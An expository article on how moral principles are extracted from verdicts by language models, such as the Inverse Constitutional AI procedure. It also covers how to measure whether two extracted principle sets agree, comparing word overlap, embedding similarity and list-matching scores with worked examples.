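# Measuring whether two sets of moral principles extracted from the same verdicts say the same thing

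## How principles are extracted from verdicts, and what agreement between two sets could mean

A moral verdict is a judgment on one case, such as that a particular lie was wrong or that a particular broken appointment was permissible. A moral principle is a general rule that covers many cases. Philosophers have long derived principles from verdicts by hand, collecting judgments they feel sure of and looking for rules that would yield them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now take a collection of verdicts and return a short list of rules in ordinary language that should account for them.

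Running the same extraction procedure twice on the same verdicts often produces two different lists of principles. Sometimes the lists differ only in wording, and sometimes one permits what the other forbids. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of agreement between lists, and the available measures can give conflicting results for the same pair.

A principle set is the list of rules extracted from the verdicts. Much of the technical literature calls it a "constitution". An extraction run is one pass of the procedure that turns verdicts into a list, and the extractor is the language model that proposes the principles. Rules have to be applied to a case to produce a verdict, so every test of a principle set on a case also involves an interpreter, which may be a model, a person or a voting rule.

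Large collections of moral verdicts exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.75 million human moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, which researchers used to train a model named Delphi. But most of the available data on extraction come from a different kind of verdict, in which a person reads two AI systems' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Both kinds involve cases, a judgment on each, and rules that account for the judgments, but the rules extracted from these comparisons are mostly about tone, detail and helpfulness.

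### Inverse Constitutional AI

The extraction procedure that later work builds on dates from 2024, when Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out both the problem and a first algorithm. The name plays on Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write down principles and a model uses them to give feedback on answers. The inverse problem starts from the feedback and looks for the principles. Formally, Findeis and colleagues want

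$$\arg\max_{c}\ \{\,\text{agreement}(p_o,\ p_M(c))\ \text{ subject to }\ |c| \le n\,\}$$

Here *c* is a principle set with at most *n* principles, *p_o* is the original collection of preferences, and *p_M(c)* is the collection of preferences that a model *M* produces when it follows *c*. "Agreement" is the percentage of comparisons on which the two collections match. The formula scores each principle set only against the data, so two sets that reconstruct the data equally well get the same score even if their principles differ. The score depends on both the principle set and the model that interprets it.

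The algorithm has five steps. In the generation step, the extractor sees one comparison at a time, with the annotator's choice marked, and proposes rules that could explain the choice. Each rule has ten words or fewer and begins "Select the response that". By default the extractor uses two prompts, one of which steers it towards bad traits, because Findeis and colleagues had trouble getting rules about both good and bad traits from a single prompt.

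This produces a large number of candidates, many of them near-duplicates. In the clustering step, an embedding model assigns each candidate a list of numbers (an embedding), so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. The standard k-means algorithm then sorts the candidates into *k* groups. Subsampling keeps one random candidate from each group and discards the rest.

In the testing step, a model reads each comparison alongside the surviving principles and records whether each principle favours the first text, favours the second or does not apply. A vote for either text counts as a hit if it matches the annotators' choice and a miss if it does not. The filtering step drops principles that do not help to reconstruct the choices and those that apply to less than 10% of the comparisons (the default threshold). It then ranks the rest by hits minus misses and keeps the top *n*.

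Testing and filtering greatly affect how well the extracted principles reproduce the annotations. Findeis and colleagues replaced both steps with a random choice among the clustered principles. They evaluated the result on AlpacaEval, a dataset of human preferences between AI answers, with every preference flipped so that the model could not score well by relying on its default preferences. Agreement with the annotations fell from 66.4% to 40.8%, below the 50% expected by chance.

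No step after generation rewrites a principle. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, identify this as the bottleneck, because the final list can only be as general as the rules the extractor guessed from single comparisons. One principle from their test runs was about a hot sauce: "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq."

### Why two runs return different lists

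Chance alone can make two lists extracted from the same verdicts differ, because the random pick from each cluster decides which wording survives, and sometimes which idea. Findeis and colleagues ran the procedure under six random seeds for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. The users had left 9 and 12 annotations. For one of them, User B, they print the best, median and worst-performing lists, each with three rules. All three lists contain the same rule, "Select the response that avoids abrupt or incomplete endings". The best and worst lists also share a rule about concluding the story more definitively. The median list has a rule about "stronger emotional engagement" where the worst has one about "a stronger emotional impact", which looks like one idea in two wordings. Only the median list has a rule in favour of a consistently dark and ominous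 tone. Even the worst list reproduced 89% of the user's choices, so performance gives little reason to reject any of the three.

Runs may also use different cases. In the AlpacaEval experiment, each seed drew its own 65 training comparisons, so nobody can use the published numbers to separate the effects of chance and sampling. Three of the six lists contained a principle in favour of verbose or redundant answers. On the flipped data, lists from six seeds reconstructed between 54% and 72% of the comparisons held out from the extractor.

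The prompt also shapes the list. For the Chatbot Arena users, Findeis and colleagues told the extractor to avoid generic rules and stick to the samples, and the lists for the other user include one rule about explaining a joke's wordplay and another about the historical timeline of the Beatles. Henneking and Beger instead asked for more general rules. They also replaced the random pick from each cluster with the candidate nearest the cluster's centre, which removes one source of chance. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.8% on a dataset they had filtered for clear-cut preferences, but barely changed on unfiltered data (60.65% before, 60.55% after).

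Even with a fixed pool of candidates, the rule for choosing among them changes which principles are selected. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) compared the original ranking by hits minus misses with a greedy method, which adds whichever principle most improves a majority vote over the list so far. Only three of the first ten principles each method selected for AlpacaEval are identical, though one list also favours "bullet points for clarity" and the other "a list format for clarity". The two methods did about equally well on unseen comparisons, with greedy selection scoring 64.5% and the ranking 64.1%, averaged over the paper's datasets and models, when a language model interpreted the principles.

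Other designs depart further from the five steps. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Kostolansky, 2024) clusters the comparisons, then writes principles for each cluster. It is an MIT thesis written at the same time as the algorithm of the same name by Findeis and colleagues. Kostolansky reports that the method failed to extract a constitution because the clusters formed around topics rather than preferences.

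### Two extractors, one dataset

Changing the extractor gives the clearest published case of two lists that fit the same data and look nothing alike. Clifford and colleagues ran the original generation procedure, followed by greedy selection, once with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and once with GPT-4o-mini. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people compared chatbot answers, many of them on controversial or value-laden topics. Of the three datasets in their study, PRISM is the closest to moral matters. When a language model applied the principles, the DeepSeek list reconstructed 65.7% of the 400 held-out comparisons and the GPT-4o-mini list 66.0%, a difference of about one comparison.

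The DeepSeek list includes "Select the response that expresses understanding of the user's concern" and a rule about fully embodying a character's traits. The GPT-4o-mini list includes "Select the response that invites further elaboration on topics" and a rule in favour of practical cashflow advice. Clifford and colleagues read the DeepSeek list as leaning towards interpersonal and narrative qualities, and the GPT-4o-mini list as leaning towards managing the interaction and giving practical advice. That seems fair for the ten principles they print from each, though several are so narrow (more detailed cleaning steps, more detailed meal descriptions) that "leaning" somewhat overstates the pattern.

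They chose this pair because the accuracies matched. It shows that lists with visibly different content can fit the same preferences about equally well, but not how often this happens. Similar accuracies were common, with all six models they tried on PRISM scoring between 65.7% and 70.3%. The two runs also used different models throughout, both to extract the principles and to apply them. With a plain majority vote as interpreter, the DeepSeek list scores 65.2% and the other 60.8%, so the accuracies no longer match.

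Two lists of principles can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. Suppose each list gets about 66% of two-way choices right. If they get the same choices wrong, they agree on nearly every choice. If their errors never overlap, they agree on only 32% of choices, and if their errors are independent, they agree on about 55%. Finding out whether the lists agree therefore requires comparing their verdicts directly.

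Better engineering might narrow the spread between runs, but part of it comes from the data, because a verdict records what somebody chose and not why. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) describe a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two chatbot answers that politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer answer, which repeats the two nonsense words and asks about them. An extractor could reasonably infer a rule favouring detail, but the reason the annotator wrote down was the tone of the other answer, which came across as dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Bell and colleagues conclude that preference annotations underdetermine principles, and their procedure gives the extractor such written reasons when the data include them.

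Findeis and colleagues also concede of their method that several quite different constitutions may perform equally well on a dataset, an instance of what the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. So a principle that reconstructs the choices need not be one that anybody used to make them.

### The promise example

A small moral example makes the underdetermination exact. Take four principle sets of one principle each:

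- A: "Breaking a promise is wrong unless it prevents serious harm."
- B: "You may go back on your word only to avert grave harm."
- C: "Breaking a promise is wrong unless the person it was made to agrees."
- D: "Breaking a promise is wrong even if it prevents serious harm."

Suppose we describe every act by three yes-or-no features: whether it breaks a promise, whether it prevents serious harm, and whether the promisee (the person who received the promise) agrees to it. That gives eight cases, and the collection holds verdicts on five of them. The four acts that break no promise are judged permissible, and the act that breaks a promise, prevents no serious harm and lacks the promisee's agreement is judged wrong.

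We need some conventions to get verdicts from the four sets. We take each "unless" to name the only exception, take D to allow no exceptions, and count an act as permissible if the rule does not forbid it. We treat "grave" as meaning the same as "serious" and "to avert" the same as "prevents".

| Case | Promise broken | Serious harm prevented | Promisee agrees | Observed verdict | A | B | C | D |
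| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | no | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| 2 | no | no | yes | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| 3 | no | yes | no | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
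| 5 | yes | no | no | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | none | permissible | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | none | wrong | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | none | permissible | permissible | permissible | wrong |

All four sets reproduce the five observed verdicts, so they all score 100% on the objective of Inverse Constitutional AI, and an extractor that returned any one of them would have succeeded. The sets disagree only on cases 6, 7 and 8, which have no observed verdicts. There are eight possible combinations of verdicts for these cases (two options for each), and the four sets produce three of them, since A and B give the same verdicts. A rule with exceptions for both harm and consent would make all three cases permissible and fit the observations just as well, and many people would probably find it more sensible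 than any of the four.

The example also shows how the deduplication steps can go wrong. A and D have nearly the same wording, so an embedding model may well place them close together. If they fall into one cluster, the random pick keeps one and discards the other before any testing, so whether the list includes an exception for serious harm depends on chance. Testing could not have distinguished them here anyway, because both rules fit the data perfectly.

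### Same wording, same verdicts, same content

Someone who asks whether two of these sets agree might have any of three things in mind.

Agreement between two sets of principles might mean that their wording is similar. A textual similarity score measures how alike two texts are, based on the words they share or on their embeddings. It is easy to compute because it needs no cases and no interpreter.

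Agreement between two sets could mean that they give the same verdicts. Behavioural agreement is the share of cases on which two sets yield the same verdict under a stated interpreter. A case put to both sets to measure this is a probe case. With all eight cases as probes and the conventions above as the interpreter, A and B agree on all eight, while A and C agree on six.

Or they might mean the content, which is what a person commits to by accepting the set. Two sets have the same content when each follows from the other, which is called mutual entailment. A and B are the only pair among the four that entail each other under the conventions above.

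The three can easily diverge. A and B have the same content but share only the word "harm". A and D share all but a word or two, but D replaces "unless" with "even if" and so condemns the act that A excuses. A measure of wording would rate the paraphrase as a disagreement and the contradiction as a near-match.

Comparing verdicts can also mislead. A and C contain different exceptions, one about consequences and one about consent, but they give different verdicts only in cases 6 and 7. If the promisees in a set of probe cases agree to a broken promise exactly when breaking it prevents serious harm, cases 6 and 7 never come up, and A and C show perfect behavioural agreement despite their different content. Such a set is plausible, since people often release someone from a promise when a lot is at stake. Conversely, an interpreter who reads "grave" as stronger than "serious" will give different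 verdicts under A and B on some moderate harm, even if whoever wrote the two rules meant the same thing by them.

If cases had only three features and the reading of each rule were fixed, two sets that agreed on all eight cases would have the same content. But real cases have features that nobody listed in advance, such as whether the promise was made under threat or whether the harm falls on a stranger. Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible cases, so twenty features give more than a million. In practice, verdicts can be compared on only a small sample of these cases, and two sets can agree on the whole sample and still differ in content.

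## Comparing the wording of two principles: shared words and embeddings

Scoring the wording of two principles is the easiest way to compare them, but methods based on shared words and on embeddings both handle poorly the small words that the meaning of a moral principle depends on, such as "not", "unless" and "even if".

### Shared words

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct words they share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

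$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

Here *X* and *Y* are the sets of words in the two texts. The score is 0 when the texts share no words and 1 when they contain the same words. In the promise example, A ("Breaking a promise is wrong unless it prevents serious harm") has ten distinct words, and D, which has "even if" in place of "unless", has eleven. They share nine words and together contain twelve distinct words.

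| Pair | Shared words | Distinct words in both | Jaccard | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and D | 9 | 12 | 0.75 | opposite verdicts when serious harm is at stake |
| A and C | 7 | 16 | 0.44 | different exceptions |
| A and B | 1 | 21 | 0.05 | same content |

The paraphrase scores lowest and the contradiction highest. B ("You may go back on your word only to avert grave harm") scores 0.04 with C and 0.05 with D, so Jaccard gives almost no sign that B is closer to A than to C or D.

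People often drop frequent function words before counting, which would make the comparison worse here. Without "a", "is", "it", "unless", "even" and "if", A and D consist of the same six words and score a perfect 1.

BLEU and ROUGE are similar to Jaccard but also count runs of consecutive words. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how much of a new text also occurs in a reference text. ROUGE, from automatic summarisation, usually measures how much of the reference occurs in the new text. Neither helps with the promise example, because seven of the nine two-word sequences in A also occur in D and none occur in B.

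### Cosine similarity

Embeddings offer a way round the paraphrase problem, since two texts with no words in common can still have similar embeddings. An embedding typically holds about a thousand numbers, or several thousand for the larger models. The usual score for two embeddings *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

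If we picture each embedding as an arrow, the cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A rule and its negation usually have a cosine close to 1 rather than −1, largely because of how developers train embedding models.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to train an embedding model. Developers give the model a sentence, a second text that should lie close to it and some others that should lie far away. Training raises the cosine similarity between the sentence and the second text relative to its similarity to the others. Those others are commonly picked at random from elsewhere in the data. A random sentence is nearly always about something else, so a model can do well just by recognising the topic, and it gets little practice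 with sentences that keep the topic but reverse the claim. Models also learn what words mean from the contexts they occur in, and "wrong" and "permissible" occur in much the same contexts.

Truong and colleagues illustrate the result with MPNet, a widely used embedding model. The sentence "Global warming is real" has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

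### Tests on negation, antonyms and exceptions

Embedding models show the same weakness in larger tests. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated as near-equivalent and negated the first sentence of each with a simple tool. The test was whether an embedding model placed the original sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. Eight recent general-purpose models did so in 77% of cases on average, ranging from 73% to 84%, where guessing would give 50%. Cao also reports nine models' scores for one headline about polar bear DNA and obesity. Eight placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored both at 0.95.

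Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, used a wider range of edits. Their program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one thing in the graph and writes a new sentence from the result. In one example the original means that you need to get somebody like Warren for a job, and the edit turns "need" into "don't need". That is close to the difference between two moral rules. Across 29 embedding models, the edited sentence scored at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase did in these shares of cases:

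| Edit | Edited sentence at least as close as the paraphrase |
| --- | --- |
| A word replaced by its antonym | 31% |
| A negation added | 29% |
| Two roles swapped (who did it to whom) | 21% |
| A detail removed | 10% |
| A word replaced by a broader one ("snake" by "animal") | 9% |

The results depended heavily on how closely the paraphrase followed the original wording. Li and colleagues used one set of paraphrases that stays close to it and another that departs from it. The model LaBSE scored 0.97 on the close set and 0.54 on the loose one, on a scale that combines two measures of accuracy. A and B in the promise example are an extreme case of a loose paraphrase, and two extractors working independently could easily produce such pairs.

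Newer models do better on average, though unevenly. Cao also ran a harder test, in which the model picks the true paraphrase from three candidates that mix negations with antonyms. Two older models scored 31% and 35%, about the 33% expected from guessing, and the eight recent ones averaged 59%. Three models built on large language models scored 82%, 59% and 55%.

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with similar edits and found negation the easiest to detect, while antonyms, swapped roles and broader words were harder. However, the model had a different task, which was to compare an English sentence and its edited version with a translation in another language. A translation usually shares few words with either English sentence, so the edited one loses the advantage in shared wording that it had in *Sentence Smith*. The result therefore doesn't show that embedding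 models have since learned negation. *ALEE* also found that accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs, even though only one sentence in the paragraph had changed. That is a reason to compare principles one at a time instead of embedding a whole list as one text.

Commercial embedding models have problems too. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) edited long documents in harmless ways, such as adding typos, and in ways that changed the meaning, such as negation. A measure succeeded on a document if it rated the harmless edits closest to the original, a summary next and the altered versions last. The best of five commercial embedding models succeeded on 32% of documents and the worst on 1%. Jaccard succeeded on 16%, and a simple count of character edits had the highest rate, 33%. The test is harsh, since a long document with a few altered statements is arguably still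 closer to the original than a summary is, so these results may not apply well to ten-word rules.

Exceptions matter more for moral principles than plain negation does, but there is less evidence on how embedding models handle them. The closest test uses search queries with exceptions, such as a request for an actor's films apart from a named one. Truong and colleagues report that MPNet ranked the right document first for 69% of such queries, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of MPNet that other researchers had trained further on negated sentences scored 47%. A model can evidently improve at handling "not" without improving at "apart from", and the same may be true of "unless".

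Neither *Sentence Smith* nor *ALEE* includes an edit that changes "all" to "some". The closest edit replaces a word with a broader one, which widens what the sentence covers, as when a rule about lying to friends becomes a rule about lying to people. The 9% for that edit in *Sentence Smith* may be too low, because Li and colleagues kept only edited sentences that a separate model confidently classed as contradicting the original, which would have removed most subtle changes of scope.

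The embeddings contain some of the missing information, but the cosine doesn't capture it well. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that match texts with images, found that adding "not" shifts a text's embedding in a fairly consistent direction. Cao used a similar pattern by giving more weight to the numbers in the embedding that best separated paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples, this raised the average on the three-candidate test from 59% to 74%.

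Truong and colleagues instead retrained MPNet on negated and hedged sentences. The cosine between the "real" and "hoax" sentences fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine for the "no doubt" sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. But retraining also lowered the model's score for sorting texts into topics, from 43.7 to 36.9. Anyone comparing principles could reasonably use an ordinary model to group rules by topic and a retrained one to compare rules within a group.

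### What a cosine of 0.8 means

A cosine of 0.8 means little on its own, because embedding models use different parts of the scale. Cao found that most models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8 to sentence pairs that people had rated as having almost nothing in common, but the E5 models gave these pairs cosines between 0.6 and 1.

Average cosines can also mislead. In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) had a language model write about films from the films' embeddings alone. They computed the cosine between each text's embedding and the film's, and asked people how well the text fitted the plot. Across 24 writing tasks, the average cosine ranged only from 0.77 to 0.96, while the human ratings ranged from 0.37 to 1. The task people rated lowest had an average cosine of 0.86, which was higher than that of a task they rated 0.91.

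One way to interpret a score is to compare it with a reference distribution, made by running the same extractor on unrelated collections of verdicts and computing the similarity of every pair of principles across them. Using the same extractor and prompt matters because extracted rules share a lot of boilerplate. The rules about abrupt endings and Sahawiq hot sauce, both quoted earlier, share only the standard opening "Select the response that". Those four words out of fifteen give them a Jaccard similarity of 0.27, more than five times the score of A and B, which mean the same thing.

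Ranking uses the same idea. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares the reasons that different chatbots give for their judgments. It uses one chatbot's comment as a search query and checks how highly another chatbot's comments on the same item rank, rather than interpreting the raw similarity of two comments. The scores are mostly high, but according to the paper, this is partly because every chatbot uses the same topic words for a given item. Likewise, a search using a principle about promises will rank other principles about promises above principles about theft, whether or not they agree with it.

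A cosine above the reference distribution therefore shows that two principles are about the same thing. To test whether they agree, people label pairs of principles as the same rule or different rules, and the researcher picks the cosine that best separates the two groups, then checks it on new pairs. The labels must be specifically about whether the rules are the same. The ratings in Cao's data largely measure shared topic, because on their scale two texts on the same topic that are not equivalent still get 0.2, and texts that differ in some important information get 0.6.

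Even a carefully chosen threshold can fail if paraphrases and contradictions have overlapping similarity scores. For the polar bear headline, one model scored the paraphrase at 0.82 and the negation at 0.94, so any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the negation.

### SaGE and the consistency of moral rules

Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) applied embeddings directly to moral rules in *SaGE* to test whether a language model follows the same rule when someone rephrases a moral question. Their measure, Semantic Graph Entropy, is unrelated to the SAGE benchmark described above.

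A language model writes five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, and each of the 11 tested models answers them. From each question and answer, a language model then writes a "rule of thumb", a short general rule behind the answer. This resembles an extraction run, except that each rule comes from a single answer. An embedding model turns the rules into vectors. The score combines the average cosine between these vectors with the entropy of their similarities, which measures how evenly the similarity is spread across the rules.

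The entropy part of SaGE probably contributes little to the score. If one of five rules had half as much total similarity to the set as each of the others, the entropy would still be 98% of its maximum. The average cosine should therefore account for nearly all the variation in the score, so SaGE has the same weaknesses as cosine similarity.

Bonagiri and colleagues applied the measure to the answers themselves, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest, at 0.681. When they applied it to the rules of thumb, the highest score was 0.575, for a Llama 2 model. They concluded that even the leading models of the time were morally inconsistent. But whether 0.681 is low depends on what unrelated answers would score with the same embedding model, which they do not report.

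Writing the rules also adds variation, as Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge. One example in their prompt pairs the answer that it is never worth fighting a losing battle with the rule "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win", which introduces cowardice, a concept not mentioned in the answer. If another run produced "You should not fight battles you will lose", the score would fall even though the model under test had given the same answer. The opposite error is also possible, because two contradictory rules can have a high cosine similarity.

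Human judgments give SaGE some support. Annotators judged whether pairs of answers were equivalent for 500 items that called for a moral opinion. SaGE, computed on the rules of thumb, had a correlation of 0.59 with their judgments, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE and 0.41 for BLEU. Embeddings clearly did better than shared words on this test, but even SaGE's correlation leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained.

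Later studies of moral consistency often look at verdicts instead. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave models from five families ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model returned the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. This suggests that verdicts could be steady even when the similarity between stated rules is low, but it does not refute SaGE, because the models are newer and ten pairs is a small sample. However, *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports inconsistency of up to 78% when models applied a single school of moral thought to closely related cases.

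### Sorting candidates

Textual similarity is still useful. It takes little computation, so one can score every pair in a pool of thousands of candidate principles, and the same model gives the same texts essentially the same score each time. Embeddings are also good at grouping texts by topic. In the tests by Goel and colleagues, the commercial embedding models scored between 0.39 and 0.48 on clustering, while the best word-based measure scored 0.21.

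Findeis and colleagues use embeddings to remove near-duplicates. They found it important not to set the number of clusters too low, because good principles may then never be tested. Using more clusters leaves some duplicates, which an optional second round of clustering can remove. A wrong merge is worse than a leftover duplicate because it can permanently delete a principle, while a duplicate wastes some computation.

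One sensible way to compare two lists is to use the score to select pairs for closer review, with a threshold low enough to include loose paraphrases. A person or a model that can tell "unless" from "even if" would then review A and D.

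## Matching whole lists of principles: coverage, splitting and order

After scoring the similarity between every principle in one list and every principle in the other, an evaluator still has to decide how to combine those scores into a single score for the two lists. The lists may have different lengths, one principle may correspond to two in the other list, and either list may contain repeated principles.

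Most published methods come from work on grading rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for judging an AI system's answer. These studies usually compare a model-written rubric with one written by a human expert, so one list is the standard for the other. When comparing two extraction runs, neither list is the standard, but the calculation is the same.

### Best matches

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, give each criterion the score of its closest counterpart in the other list and then take averages. Let the reference list contain the criteria $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and the generated list $\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_n$, and let *s* be any similarity score between 0 and 1. Then

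$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,s(\hat c_j,c_i),\qquad R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,s(c_i,\hat c_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, *P*, is low when the generated list contains material that the reference lacks. Recall, *R*, is low when the generated list leaves out material that the reference contains. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. When both lists come from extraction runs, either can serve as the reference, because swapping them exchanges *P* and *R* and leaves F1 unchanged.

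Averages can hide gaps, so Dhole and Agichtein also count failures at a threshold τ:

$$\text{Missed@}\tau=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[\max_j s(c_i,\hat c_j)<\tau\big],\qquad \text{Hallucinations@}\tau=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\max_i s(\hat c_j,c_i)<\tau\big]$$

$$\text{Redundancy@}\tau=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathbf 1\big[s(\hat c_j,\hat c_k)>\tau\big]$$

Missed is the share of reference criteria without a good enough match, and Hallucinations is the corresponding share of generated criteria. Redundancy is the share of pairs within the generated list that are too similar. "Hallucination" is the wrong word when comparing extraction runs, because a principle that only one run returns is not necessarily an error.

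Dhole and Agichtein tested the measures on HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. They had the model Qwen3-14B write its own rubrics, and a smaller model scored each pair of criteria from 0 (unrelated) to 9 (same meaning). With instructions alone, F1 was 0.52 on 300 questions. Their method, RubricRAG, also shows the model human rubrics for similar questions, which raised F1 to 0.57. On a separate set of research tasks, F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

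Training the model on physicians' rubrics instead made its wording more like theirs, raising a ROUGE version of F1 from 0.19 to 0.25, but F1 fell to 0.48. So the choice of *s* can determine which of two lists scores as closer to the reference.

### One-to-one assignment

Best-match scoring lets several principles share one counterpart. One-to-one assignment allows each principle at most one partner and seeks the set of pairs with the highest total score, *W*. Choosing the best pair first and then the next best can miss this total, because the first pair may use up a principle that was another's only good match. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the highest total.

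*PulseBench-Tab* (2026), a benchmark for extracting tables from documents, divides *W* by the length of each list to get precision and recall. F1 then simplifies to

$$F_1=\frac{2W}{m+n}$$

Other denominators give different scores. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026), which scores limitations that a model writes for research papers, works through a case with three predictions, four targets and a total of 1.8. Dividing by the four targets gives 0.45, and dividing by the three possible pairs gives 0.60. Dividing by the length of the shorter list ignores anything extra in the longer one, so it would be a poor way to detect principles that only one run returned.

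One-to-one matching is convenient when every run returns the same number of items. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare five runs that differed only in their random seed. The items were 15 features that a small network had found in a language model's internal activity. Across the ten pairs of runs, 93.3% of features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on much larger networks. Researchers could test runs that extract principles in the same way, but they would need to choose a cutoff that suits their embedding model.

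To see how the two methods differ, take two short lists of moral principles. The scores in this matrix are invented.

| | Y1: "Keep your word and tell the truth." | Y2: "Protect people from grave harm." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X1: "Keep your promises." | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| X2: "Do not lie." | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| X3: "Prevent serious harm." | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Matching each principle with its highest-scoring counterpart in the other set gives scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 for X, an average of 0.73, and 0.7 and 0.9 for Y, an average of 0.80. F1 is then 0.77. One-to-one assignment pairs X1 with Y1 and X3 with Y2, for a total score of 1.6, and leaves X2 unmatched. This lowers F1 to 2 × 1.6 / 5 = 0.64.

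### Choosing a threshold

Many studies turn the scores into yes-or-no matches, counting a pair as 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. For the invented matrix, the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of method:

| Threshold | Best-match F1 | One-to-one F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none (scores as they stand) | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
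| 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Real lists show the same sensitivity. For RubricRAG, the share of missed criteria was 2% at a threshold of 0.1 and 41% at 0.2. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, repeated the comparison on HealthBench with newer models and got F1 scores of around 0.5. They also report how many generated criteria reach each cutoff on the scale from 0 to 9. The figures below are for criteria that an existing AI answer already satisfied:

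| Best score at least | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| 3 | 75% | 81% | 69% |
| 5 | 46% | 53% | 41% |
| 7 | 26% | 29% | 22% |
| 9 | 4% | 5% | 3% |

These columns fall steadily from the lowest cutoff to the highest, so most best matches are partial, and how many of them count depends on the cutoff. If each criterion had either a clear counterpart or none, the columns would stay nearly flat.

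However, the ranking of the three models is the same at every cutoff. *SEFORA* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI feedback on student essays, likewise reached the same main conclusions with and without a threshold. So a threshold may do little harm when the goal is to find which of several lists is closest to a reference. But judging whether two extraction runs agree depends on the absolute score, which varies heavily with the threshold and with how the judge's prompt defines similarity.

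Longer lists also produce more false matches. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated pairs, and its errors are independent. If a principle has no true counterpart in the other list, the judge will still match it to something 23% of the time when that list has five principles and 54% of the time when it has fifteen. A reference distribution from unrelated verdicts, like the one described for single principles, therefore needs lists of the same lengths as the two being compared.

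In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether each generated criterion is equivalent to a human one, instead of using a numerical threshold. Two matching models agreed on 85% of these decisions, and one of them agreed with human experts on 79% of a sample of 200. That is decent, but an error in one decision out of five could easily change the result for a list of five principles.

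Their results also show why precision and recall should appear alongside F1. Two rubric generators, CheckEval and RocketEval, had nearly identical F1 scores (38.2 and 38.3) but differed in precision and recall. CheckEval wrote 14.6 criteria on average and recovered 54% of the human ones, but 69% of its own criteria matched no human criterion. RocketEval wrote 4.4 on average and recovered 35%, and 54% of its own matched no human criterion.

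### Splitting and merging

In the invented example, neither method gives a score near 1, even though X and Y have nearly the same content. Y1 combines what X1 and X2 state separately, and the harm principles are paraphrases of each other.

Deleting X2, "Do not lie", raises both scores to 0.80, even though X now has nothing about telling the truth and is further from Y in content. The best-match score rises because Y1 keeps its 0.7 with X1, while the weakest score in X drops out of the average. The one-to-one score rises because every principle now has a partner. Best-match scoring doesn't check whether a broad principle has counterparts for all of its parts, and one-to-one assignment treats the second part as surplus.

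One-to-one assignment also limits F1 when one run splits the other's principles. If one run splits each of the other's *k* principles in two, there are 3*k* principles in total but at most *k* pairs, so F1 cannot exceed 2/3 even if every half scores 1 against the original.

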